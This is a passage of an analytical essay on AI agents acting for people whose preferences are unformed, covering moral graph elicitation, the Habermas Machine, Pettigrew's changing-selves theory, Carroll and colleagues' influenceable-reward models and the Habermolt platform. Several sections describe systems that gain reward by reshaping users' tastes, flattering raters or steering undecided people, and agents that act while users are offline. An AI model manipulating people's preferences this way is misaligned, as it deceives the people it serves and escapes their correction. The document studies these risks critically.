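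The gain from reflection is harder to explain, because participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. In interviews, five of the 21 apple judges said the model's suggestions prompted them to rethink what respect meant. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may well be one. But when people adopt a criterion the model proposed, their later labels become easier for that model to predict. The nine-point gain could come from the model learning about the participants, from their views moving closer to the model's guess, or from both. Researchers could separate these effects by giving randomly chosen groups different suggestions and checking whether their labels diverge.

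The second stage has another problem when a person is undecided. A score near 0.5 may mean that the model can't predict her view, or that she doesn't have one. The rule for choosing examples therefore tends to pick questions on which she has no view, and the finished reward model classifies even a score of 0.51 as definitely "respectful".

### Asking which value is wiser

The resident has no view on the car charge, but she has made hard choices about money and her son before. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to use such experience. In their method, moral graph elicitation, people describe what they pay attention to when they choose instead of giving a verdict.

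A chatbot interviews the participant about a difficult request someone might make to an AI system. If she answers with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects, when she has lived by it, or whom she admires for living by it. It then drafts a card listing what she pays attention to, leaving out anything that is only a means to something else, and she edits the card until she is satisfied. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion, for example, whether it allows an intimate conversation counts as a value, but whether it is open does not.

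Next, a language model writes short stories about people who used to act on one card and now act on another. Participants say whether the person became wiser, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". The researchers count one value as wiser than another if someone who has learnt to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it makes clear what mattered in the other or balances it against something else. When a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the system draws an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. These arrows make up the moral graph.

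Klingefjord and colleagues find the top values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from values that themselves score highly. Suppose most residents agree that "protect children's lungs" is wiser than "keep driving cheap", and a smaller number, shown a different story, agree that "help families carry the cost of clean air" is wiser still. If each value passes on 85% of its score, as is usual for web pages, the three scores are in the ratio 1 to 1.85 to 2.57, so the third value ranks first even though fewer people voted on it.

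Ranking values by PageRank can give more weight to people with relevant experience. One question put to 500 Americans was how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Among participants who had considered one themselves, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It climbed the PageRank list as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. PageRank can also let a few people's judgement near the top of a chain outweigh many votes further down.

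Participants took about 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. The abstract reports that 89% thought the graph was fair, but participants saw their own value beside two neighbouring ones and judged whether its position was fair, which is much easier than judging the whole graph.

This method has an advantage over a survey for an undecided person, because she can describe how she chose between overtime and a hospital appointment without having any opinion on traffic policy. But her card won't show how many pounds a week cleaner air is worth to her, so the agent still has to work out her vote from her values. The method also assumes that most apparent conflicts between values disappear once people explain themselves, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that it offers no way to resolve real contests of power.

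The stories are the weakest part, because the language model writes each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. A simple check would be to show half the participants a story in which the change runs the other way. If most people in each group found the change they read about wise, the arrows would reflect the storytelling more than participants' values.

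*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) treats the moral graph as one example of a broader class called thick models of value. A thick model restricts what may count as a value and records how values support, correct or balance one another. A ranking of options doesn't record the reasons behind it, and a free-text principle such as "be helpful" can mean almost anything. With a thick model, a system could distinguish a change of mind that a person endorses on reflection from drift under outside pressure. If a user says she wants to live healthily, an assistant built this way might find out that she means enjoying physical activity, rather than try to improve her test results.

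The paper extends the idea from individual assistants to markets and governments. AI representatives could use a graph of a population's values to respond to new situations faster than a poll could. Using the graph this way would need far more evidence than one study of Americans. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. The paper shares three authors with the original study and reports no new trial of the graph.

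The paper raises a problem with systems that store values as free text, but the problem affects all these interviews. After a long conversation with a model, it is hard to tell the preferences users would have reported anyway from suggestions they merely accepted. A structured card may keep out slogans, but a model also helps write the card, and a user can accept a well-phrased line on it as easily as any other suggestion.

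### Giving people a draft to criticise

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, works with a group instead of one person. It goes through the same rounds of opinions, drafts and critiques as the discussions that Jarrett and colleagues used.

The system chooses a draft by simulated election. One model writes a set of candidate drafts, perhaps 32. A second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings with a ranked-choice voting rule, then shows the group either the winner or several leading drafts to rank themselves. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

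Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and liked the revised statements better than the first drafts. Groups also ended up less divided than they began. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revisions gave the minority somewhat more than its proportional share.

Reacting to a draft may suit an undecided person better than starting from a blank page. The resident might have nothing to say about car charges in general, yet notice immediately that a statement about "commuters" leaves out people who work at night. But the draft also gives her a starting point that a machine chose. Groups could become less divided because members understood one another better, or because the same well-written paragraph influenced them all.

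The election also requires a ranking from everybody. Suppose two members of a group of five favour one statement, two favour another, and the resident has written only that she hasn't thought about it. The second model will still predict a ranking for her, and its guess decides the winner. On the newer Habermolt platform, agents write the opinions too, often while their users are away.

### Recording "no view yet"

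None of these systems ends up with a record that the person is undecided. Li's participants could say anything in the interview, but they had to answer yes or no in the test that followed. In the moral graph study, participants could answer "not sure" when judging a story, but the resulting graph either includes an arrow or leaves it out.

A single probability can't show whether the resident has formed a preference, just as one round of questions couldn't separate the towns that split 60 to 40. An agent that stores only a 0.6 chance that she will say "yes" can't tell what to do next. She may have made up her mind, in which case one clear question will reveal her answer. Or she may well have no answer to reveal, in which case the agent should explain the options or ask how she would like to decide.

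Recording "no view yet" also protects her later. If the agent records her Friday "no" as a preference, it may treat her first considered opinion as an inconsistency, or average the two. A dated blank entry shows that the agent should ask again.

A "no view" option can mislead. Some people who lean one way would choose it to save effort, or because they don't think their opinion counts. If those people were mostly poorer or less educated, a system that set their answers aside would shift influence towards richer and better-educated people. The option may also group people who are torn with people who have never thought about the matter, though the two need quite different help.

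A short follow-up would deal with much of this. The agent could ask the resident whether she has thought about the charge before, which outcome would worry her most, and what she would want to know. She may have no favourite among the three options and still be sure that she couldn't afford to pay every night. That is enough to vote against a charge on every car if there were a vote, and the agent can record that constraint without inventing the rest of her ranking.

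### Acting now or waiting for her to decide

Once the agent has recorded that the resident is undecided, it has to choose between acting anyway and waiting. Suppose the city offers to pay residents who permanently give up their parking permits. Accepting is worth 10 to the resident if she comes to want the deal and −10 if she doesn't, and declining is worth 0. The agent estimates a 0.6 chance that she will come to want it.

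If the agent accepts now, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

If it waits until she has decided, it accepts only when she wants the deal. With $c$ for the cost of waiting, such as a smaller payment or the time she spends thinking, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 - c = 6 - c$$

Waiting is better as long as she loses less than 4 by it, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 4.

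The decision depends heavily on the deal being irreversible. If she could get her permit back later and would lose only 2 by changing her mind, accepting now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, and waiting would make sense only if it cost less than 0.8. Waiting is also worth less if she might still be undecided when the offer closes. If there is a 30% chance of that, and the agent then has to accept on the original odds, waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 before costs, so it is better than accepting now only if it costs less than 2.8.

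The agent will talk to the resident while she makes up her mind, and what it says may change the 0.6, which everything above treats as a fact about her. Suppose she would come to want the deal with probability 0.8 if the agent opened with her son's asthma, and 0.4 if it opened with her drive to work.

| Chance that she comes to want it | Accept now | Wait, before costs | Waiting wins if it costs less than |
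|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In the top row, accepting now is worse than turning the deal down, so waiting only has to beat 0.

An agent that tries to maximise the value of waiting will open with the asthma, because that raises the value from 4 to 8. The deal, her job and her son's health are the same in both conversations, so the extra 4 comes entirely from her being more likely to say "yes". The opening may have helped her see something important to her that she had overlooked, or it may have been a one-sided prompt that pushed her into giving up a permit she needed. The value is 8 in either case, so it measures the questioner's influence as well as her preference.

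The agent can still use the calculation for a narrower purpose, which is deciding whether to wait. If the penalty for waiting is 1, waiting is better in every row, so the agent doesn't need to settle which opening is fair. If the penalty is 3, waiting is better in the first two rows but worse in the third, so whether to act at once depends on how the agent would have asked. Researchers with many residents could assign the openings at random and measure how much the answers differ, but an agent with one resident sees only her answer to the opening it chose, because it can't ask her again as if for the first time.

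## Which preferences should count when a system changes them?

The resident might give up her parking permit and be glad she did if the agent opened with asthma, but keep it and be just as glad if the agent opened with her drive to work. Either preference would be hers, but the agent would have helped produce it, so her satisfaction can't show that the agent chose the right opening.

A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option while leaving the others open. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates the people nudges affect into those who already know what they want and need help getting it, those who struggle with self-control, and those whose later preferences depend on the nudge itself. The resident belongs to the last group. Philosophers have mostly studied her problem in decisions people make for themselves, such as whether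 to have a child.

### Deciding whether to become a vampire

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering you a single chance to join the undead. You have prepared by touring castles in Romania and talking to his minions, who are charming and think the choice is easy.

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that such a choice changes a person in two ways. First, she learns what something is like, which nobody could have told her beforehand. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of the durian fruit. Hearing that it smells like dead rats doesn't tell you how it tastes or whether you will like it. Second, some experiences alter a person's core preferences and goals.

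Standard decision theory asks a person to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* explains why Paul thinks this method fails for a choice like becoming a vampire. You can't know how good a vampire's life would be for you until you have lived one. Becoming a vampire would also change your preferences, so even honest testimony from Dracula's minions would reflect vampire tastes rather than your current ones.

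The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat their own future values as one more thing they are uncertain about, like the weather. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book manuscript, imagines learning from other parents that 30% of them value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. Someone who thinks these odds apply to him can calculate

$$0.3 \times (-12) + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 10 = -0.8$$

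If he values remaining child-free at 0, he should not adopt. He can decide this from how much he might value being a parent and the probability of each value, without knowing what being a parent is like.

Paul answers that a person who decides this way becomes alienated from the decision, because he has let data about other people replace his own perspective, much as someone might settle a moral question by asking what most people think. Pettigrew finds the comparison unfair, because a person who consults other parents is looking for evidence about his own values, unlike someone who defers to the majority and stops asking what he himself thinks.

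That seems right, but the evidence has to be good. Sarah Moss, another philosopher, objects that figures like these don't let a person know his own case, because he belongs to many groups at once. Parents in general may split 30-60-10, while parents who hesitated for ten years may split quite differently. An AI system that forecasts a user's future tastes from the tastes of people like her has the same problem.

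### A weighted sum of past, present and future selves

Forecasting future values still leaves open which values should decide. Pettigrew treats a person as a collection of selves at different times, with the present self choosing on behalf of them all. For each possible outcome, he takes the value that each self would put on it and forms a weighted average:

$$U(\text{outcome}) = \sum_i w_i \, u_i(\text{outcome}), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

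Here $u_i$ is the value self $i$ puts on the outcome, and $w_i$ is the weight the present self gives to self $i$. The person chooses the option with the highest expected value on this combined scale.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He now values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, and would keep those values if he didn't adopt. If he did adopt, he would come to value parenthood at 128. He gives his present self three-quarters of the weight and his future self the rest, so adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, while not adopting scores 12. Adopting scores higher even though he currently prefers not to.

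In the other case, the man values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he became a parent, he would value parenthood at only 12 and a child-free life at 8. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and staying child-free scores 120. Not adopting therefore scores higher, even though he prefers parenthood now and would still prefer it as a parent. Pettigrew thinks this is the right answer, because living with a slight regret is better than living a life one values very little.

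The theory's advice depends heavily on how much weight each self gets. Susanne Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that rationality puts almost no limits on these weights, so the theory gives little guidance about what to do. Pettigrew replies that some weights are more reasonable than others. Every self should normally get some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve extra weight, and so may a future self who will bear most of the consequences. A person may also favour selves who share more of her memories and values.

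Burri tests that last suggestion on Fernando, who wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that once retired he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. If he favours the self closest to him now, he gives to charity. Fernanda's values will change in the opposite direction, so by the same reasoning she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later, more generous self. She complains that Pettigrew's theory can accommodate either weighting, but adds that no work in decision theory can do much better.

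Flexible weights may be tolerable when a person is deciding about her own life, because she sets them and lives with the result. They are more worrying when a system or its developer sets them for her.

### The viewer with two sets of tastes

In a simple example, a video app's viewer watches documentaries and rates her evenings 6 out of 10 if the app leaves her tastes alone. The app could instead gradually teach her to love short, fast clips. She would rate an evening of clips 2 by her old tastes and 9 by her new ones.

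| Rule | Leave her alone | Change her tastes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by her initial tastes | 6 | 2 | Leave her alone |
| Judge by the tastes she ends up with | 6 | 9 | Change her |
| Act only if both sets of tastes approve | 6 | Old tastes object | Leave her alone |
| Weighted sum, with weight $w$ on the old self | 6 | $2w + 9(1-w)$ | Depends on $w$ |

In the last row, changing her wins if $9 - 7w > 6$, so the old self's weight $w$ must be below 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights, changing her scores 5.5, so the system leaves her alone. If the old self gets a quarter of the weight, changing her scores 7.25, so the system changes her.

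The three ratings don't show whether the change would be good for her. The same ratings could describe someone who likes quiet evenings (6), would hate to spend them practising the cello (2), and would love it after a year of lessons (9). Many people would approve of the cello teacher but not the app, although every rule in the table treats the two alike.

The weighted sum has a further weakness when the system can influence the ratings. If ratings had no upper limit and the app could raise the new rating from 9 to 20, the threshold would rise from 3/7 to 7/9, and equal weights would favour changing the viewer. In the case of Pettigrew's first parent, the future value is 128, so the sum favours adopting unless the man gives his present self at least 97% of the weight. If no rating can exceed 10, the sum won't favour changing the viewer as long as her old self has at least half the weight,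 because even a perfect score for the clips would bring the sum only to 6.

Both selves must also mean the same thing by their ratings. If an evening with a cheerful app makes the viewer rate everything two points higher, her new 9 equals a 7 on her old scale, and the threshold falls to 1/5.

### How training can reward a system for changing people

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem in systems that act repeatedly. It modifies the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The standard model has states $S$, actions $A$, a rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $R$ that scores each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

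Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward version adds a set $\Theta$ of possible "cognitive states". Each one, written $\theta$, covers whatever affects a person's judgement of the agent, including her preferences, beliefs and moods, and has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world:

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

An action can therefore change both what happens next and how the person will judge it. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state she could reach. Recording $\theta$ as part of the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone must still decide which version of her should score each step.

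Most existing training methods make that decision without saying so. A recommender system trained on clicks scores each moment by the person's tastes at that moment:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is the number of steps the system plans for. Suppose that the app can convert the viewer in one evening. Her old tastes give that evening a 2, and her new tastes give each later one a 9. Over two evenings, leaving her alone earns 12 and converting her earns 11. Over three, leaving her alone earns 18 and converting her earns 20, and over thirty the totals are 180 and 263. The training algorithm doesn't need to represent manipulation as a goal. It only has to find that policies which convert viewers score higher, just as Mansbridge's anticipatory politician can gain votes by changing what voters want.

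Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who can change from one set of tastes to another but not back. If her average score after the change would be higher than any policy could achieve without it, then a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing her.

Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. It removes influence that takes many steps to produce a reward, but it can encourage influence whose harms come later. Clickbait gets a click today but makes the user trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

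RLHF works somewhat differently because raters usually judge an answer after reading it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring the whole interaction by the person's final state. A model can then earn a higher score by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward information, as long as this wins her over before she chooses. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. If the assistant is trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than improving her diet. She would end up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

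### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues show that fixing the reward function at the start, so that the system gains nothing by changing the person, fails in two ways. If the developers fit the reward model after the viewer has come to love clips, the app will keep her on clips, and will even steer her back to them if she starts returning to documentaries. Refitting the model later won't necessarily help, because by then she may ask for more clips.

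Holding the reward fixed can also push a person away from the preferences it was based on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he will hate it, with a reward of −10 per step. The best policy according to his initial ambition is to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him forever.

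Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement counts:

| Notion | Which tastes judge the agent | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The tastes she has at each moment | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The tastes she ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The tastes she starts with | Locks her in, or satisfies an old ambition at her later expense |
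| Natural shifts | The tastes she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current tastes, provided they develop as they would have without the system | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current tastes, one step ahead | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
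| Privileged reward | One set of tastes that someone has declared correct | Somebody must choose the set, and the system may still push her away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every set of tastes she could reach | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition counts as a privileged-reward approach here because it relies on one idealised version of people's wishes. Derek's case shows why finding the right version may not be enough. Even if his ambition were the correct standard, an assistant that maximised it would leave him with different tastes and make him miserable.

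The last notion is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow good influence without first defining it. The system may act only if the person, in every cognitive state they could reach, would rate its policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where switching to any other would not raise the person's rating in one state without lowering it in another. Under this rule, a tutor could teach a pupil something if the pupil would approve both before and after the lesson.

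The requirement is stricter than it sounds because it covers every state that some policy could produce, including states that never occur. If the app could turn the viewer into someone who despises documentaries, that possible viewer's objection would block a plan to recommend better ones, even if she never comes to exist. The requirement therefore leaves a system with fewer permitted ways to help people as its power to change them grows.

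These examples show that each of the eight rules can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues built the examples by hand, and assumed that the system already knew the person's possible reward functions and how they change. They also needed a "do nothing" action as a baseline, which is hard to define for an app that someone opens every day. The eight rules don't include Pettigrew's weighted sum, though using it would require someone to choose the weights.

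Their most important result may be that we can't identify the right rule from the mathematics alone. They point out that an influence can look objectionable or desirable depending on the story told about the same numbers, as with the clips and the cello. A developer therefore needs some information about how the change happened, as well as the ratings before and after it.

### Limits on the change itself

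Kanwal and Tran try to include that information. Their model keeps track of the world $x_t$, the person's preferences $\theta_t$ and her beliefs $b_t$. It also separates the system's action $a_t$ from what they call the interaction structure $m_t$, which covers how the system frames options, presents information and asks for input:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

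Recommending that the resident give up her permit is an action, while opening with asthma is part of the interaction structure. In the model, either can change what she wants. Designers and institutions set the interaction structure, so separating it from actions makes it easier to see whether her preferences changed because of what the algorithm learnt or because of how people built the product.

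Engineers call this a control problem because the system steers preferences that keep changing and that it can't observe directly. It tries to raise its estimate of the person's well-being, using only policies that meet five conditions.

One condition is inner coherence. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values, and limit how much conflict between these layers the system may cause over time. For example, someone who works longer hours to support her family may find that the hours undermine the family life she wanted to protect, and a good assistant should not make this conflict worse. But coherence is not enough on its own, because the app could easily achieve it in the wrong way, ending the conflict between the clips the viewer watches and her wish to read more by making her stop wanting to read.

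Another is reflective endorsement, which means that the person, as she is at the end, must not seriously object to what happened. This has the same weakness as final reward, so Kanwal and Tran add a condition on how far the system may move her. They compare her expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

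The function $d$ measures distance, $B$ is the total budget for influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any one time. Suppose the viewer's liking for clips would have stayed at 3, but the app raises it to 5 and holds it there for ten days. The gap is then 2 each day, and the total is 20.

Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. With a limit of 2, the app could move the resident two points overnight but not three points gradually over a year. Comparing averages can also hide influence. Suppose the resident would have stayed at 5 on the car charge, but an agent picks its opening argument by tossing a coin, so that she ends up at 8 or at 2. If her rating represents her preferences, the average is still 5 and the measured influence is zero. Limiting the change between steps would fix the first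 problem, and comparing the whole range of likely outcomes would fix the second.

Their epistemic integrity condition requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences not grow, on average. It does not apply to moral disagreements. An agent that exaggerated the effect of traffic on asthma would fail, but one that told her only true things in favour of the charge could pass.

The remaining condition, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the system to keep more of the resident's options open when it is less sure what she wants. This suits people with unformed preferences best, since the system can do something for the resident before she has a view. It is the only one of the five conditions for which Kanwal and Tran offer no formal constraint.

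Kanwal and Tran don't claim to have a finished method. They list several open questions: how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure distance and conflict, how to estimate factual error, how much of each to tolerate, and which baseline to use. The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. A cello tutoring app changes a pupil enormously compared with no app, but perhaps little more than a human teacher would. They also point out that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

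They object that inaction always satisfies Carroll and colleagues' rule of unambiguous improvement. This isn't quite correct, because although inaction always passes the requirement that no version of the person objects, the full rule excludes it when another policy would be better for one version and worse for none. Such policies may be rare, though, so their practical worry stands. Their own conditions would permit more, but nobody can say whether the video app meets them until somebody supplies the measurements and limits.

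### Four tests for helping and steering

A developer who can't measure preferences this precisely could use simpler tests. Four natural ones are whether the person could inspect the reasons that changed her preferences, whether she consented beforehand, whether she endorses the change afterwards, and whether she can undo it.

Inspecting the reasons rules out a lot of manipulation. Pettigrew describes a cafeteria that lists healthy food first because people tend to choose whatever they see first. A customer who picks the salad for that reason would probably not give its place on the list as a reason. But an agent can also steer someone with reasons that are open to inspection. Suppose it knows fifty true facts about the car charge and shows the resident the six most likely to win her over, each with a source. She can check all six and still not learn that night workers in another city lost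 their jobs. By Disch's standard of reflexivity, that omission is a fault. The test can also be too strict, since a preference can come from an experience that nobody can put into an argument, such as tasting durian.

Requiring consent beforehand protects the tastes a system is about to change. It would have stopped the app from converting the viewer without asking. But Derek would gladly have consented to become a poet, and that consent would give the assistant no good reason to keep encouraging him once he hated it. If Paul is right, Derek also couldn't have known what he was agreeing to.

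Richard Thaler and Sunstein proposed judging nudges roughly by whether the person endorses them afterwards. As Pettigrew explains it, a nudge is legitimate if the person would later be glad of it, given full evidence, time to think and no irrational habits of thought. He tests this standard on Deborah, who wants a baby and is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, her child will face no such risk. If somebody nudged her to conceive now, she would love that particular child and be glad she hadn't waited, since waiting would have meant a different child. She would therefore endorse the nudge even though it was wrong.

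Requiring both consent beforehand and endorsement afterwards isn't enough either. Pettigrew's second parent prefers parenthood before and after the nudge, yet it would move him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. Pettigrew's own test also requires approval at both times, but it uses the weighted sum to measure approval, and so blocks this nudge. The test permits nudging the first parent towards adoption, although Pettigrew called that nudge apparently illegitimate earlier in the same paper.

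Reversibility limits the damage when the other tests fail, but it doesn't rule out every bad influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. If it stops, he immediately returns to his old self, so the influence is completely reversible. Yet Bob originally wanted the system never to show him such videos, and while he believes in the conspiracies he wants more of them, so he won't ask it to stop. The test also rejects some good changes, such as learning to read, which a child can't choose to undo.

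The four tests together would catch Derek, Deborah and Bob, but they would not settle the parking permit case. Suppose the city lets residents reclaim their permits within a year. The resident asks the agent for advice, checks every fact it gives her, and is content with her decision a year later. All of this could be true whether the agent opened with asthma or with her drive to work, so both openings would pass all four tests while leading her to opposite decisions. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach a similar conclusion about life-changing decisions. People might be happy with either choice, so their later judgement can't identify the better one, though some independent standard of welfare might.

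Pettigrew sets a higher bar for a government that wants to nudge people who haven't yet settled what they value. It needs strong evidence that they would have arrived at the values it is nudging them toward on their own. Otherwise it is shaping its citizens' values, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He extends the worry to any actor with significant power over someone's life, which could include an agent that handles all of the resident's dealings with the council. The agent rarely has such evidence about her, and *DeliberationBench* found that even a short chat can move opinion. The agent could show her both openings in random order and let an opponent of the deal write the case against it. Whichever opening came first might still sway her, but the agent would no longer be choosing the direction.

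## Who can correct a model that speaks for people?

If the agent shows the resident both openings, she can object that one is unfair. She loses that chance if the agent votes on Monday while she is asleep after a night shift. After the vote, objecting helps her only if she learns what the agent did and can still change the result.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) treat authorisation and accountability, which Pitkin called the formal side of representation, as forms of control. Some people will always hold more power than others, but in a democracy every citizen has an equal right to contribute to the procedure that controls that power.

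The resident can authorise an agent without having a view on the car charge. In January she could have told it that it may vote on local transport, must ring her first if a decision would cost her money, and should abstain if she doesn't answer. Being able to predict her answers doesn't give an agent this permission. The builders of Habermolt, a platform on which agents deliberate for their users, acknowledge in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that learning what someone would prefer falls far short of a mandate to act for her.

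A person who has no opinion on an issue will find it harder to hold an agent accountable for its vote, because she has nothing to compare the vote with. If she forms an opinion later, it may be based partly on reading what the agent said in her name. She can still complain about how the agent behaved, for instance that it never called her.

### How Habermolt speaks for absent users

Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and three colleagues put the Habermolt site online to find out what happens when agents deliberate for people who aren't there. When they wrote the paper *Habermolt* in May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, and its 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions.

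The agent first interviews a new user and writes what it learns into a memory, a plain text document that it draws on in every later deliberation. Low and Duys admit that this gives the agent a lot of influence. In their example, a parent leans towards banning social media for under-15s if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against a ban if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

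The user also sets how often her agent looks for new deliberations. Each time, it goes through the open ones, joins those where it rates its memory of her as good enough, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences without contacting her. If she sends it to a particular deliberation instead, it first interviews her on that topic and updates its memory.

Agents can read all the opinions and propose a statement that the whole group might accept. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares them in pairs, picks a winner. Most deliberations have no fixed end. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform recounts the votes with that statement in the middle of the other agents' rankings, where it stays until those agents next look at it. The group's position can therefore change while all its members are offline.

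Users can edit the memory, the opinions, the rankings and any statement their agent proposed, and each edit triggers a recount. Since few people would visit the site just to check, the platform sends everyone a weekly email. A language model compares the agent's recent actions with its memory of the user, estimates how likely each is to misrepresent her, and puts the riskiest at the top of the email with a link to correct it.

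This check would probably miss the resident's problem. If the agent's memory contains her Friday "no", an opinion against the charge matches it, and the email will lead with something else. The language model compares what the agent wrote with the agent's own notes, so it can't detect a mistake in the notes.

Habermolt instructs agents writing opinions to say they have no clear position if their memory gives no clear signal, but it also forbids them to present both sides or use words such as "however". A resident torn for a year between her neighbours' wages and cleaner air would therefore have to appear either decided or without a view. An agent that reports no position must still rank every statement from best to worst. The Schulze method can count ballots with ties, so the platform could let such an agent rank statements equally.

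### Opinions that begin with the same four words

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, using cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

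Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly closer to everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15). Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of language models, were just as alike, with a similarity of 0.747. Low and colleagues suspect that agents express the model's default opinion on a topic instead of using what they know about their user. That would fit the earlier voting experiment, in which the trustees' votes drifted towards their model's own answers.

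The comparison is only suggestive. It includes 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own but only 33 that followed an interview. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't explain the whole gap, but people who complete an interview have usually picked the topic themselves and may hold more distinctive views on it. Similarity also doesn't measure error, since opinions written for people who agree should be similar.

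A shared default could do damage, though, when people are undecided. Suppose that of 100 residents with agents, 15 firmly support the car charge, 15 firmly oppose it, and 70 have no view. If the model has a mild bias toward car charges and the agents report that bias as the view of the undecided residents, the council will read 85 opinions in favour and 15 against. A survey of the same town might have found the undecided residents guessing in both directions, so the council would at least have seen disagreement.

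A related difficulty is that the group statements can represent participants well but be hard for a policymaker to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing such statements from opinions gathered in ten deliberations, with two language models as judges. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that best represented the participants. Against a simple summary by a single model, it won 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other. But its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for whether a policymaker could act on them, while those from a single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

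The paper concludes that statements can't be both highly representative and highly practical. That may be true, but the two judges disagreed sharply about how representative the specific statements were. These statements won 26% of comparisons with one judge and 87% with the other, and no user rated any of them. Vague statements are also harder to correct. The resident could easily object to "every driver pays £5 a night", but would struggle to find the error in "transport policy should be fair to everyone".

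### Eight users out of 91

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only eight had revised one. Low and Duys say they designed revision as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important part.

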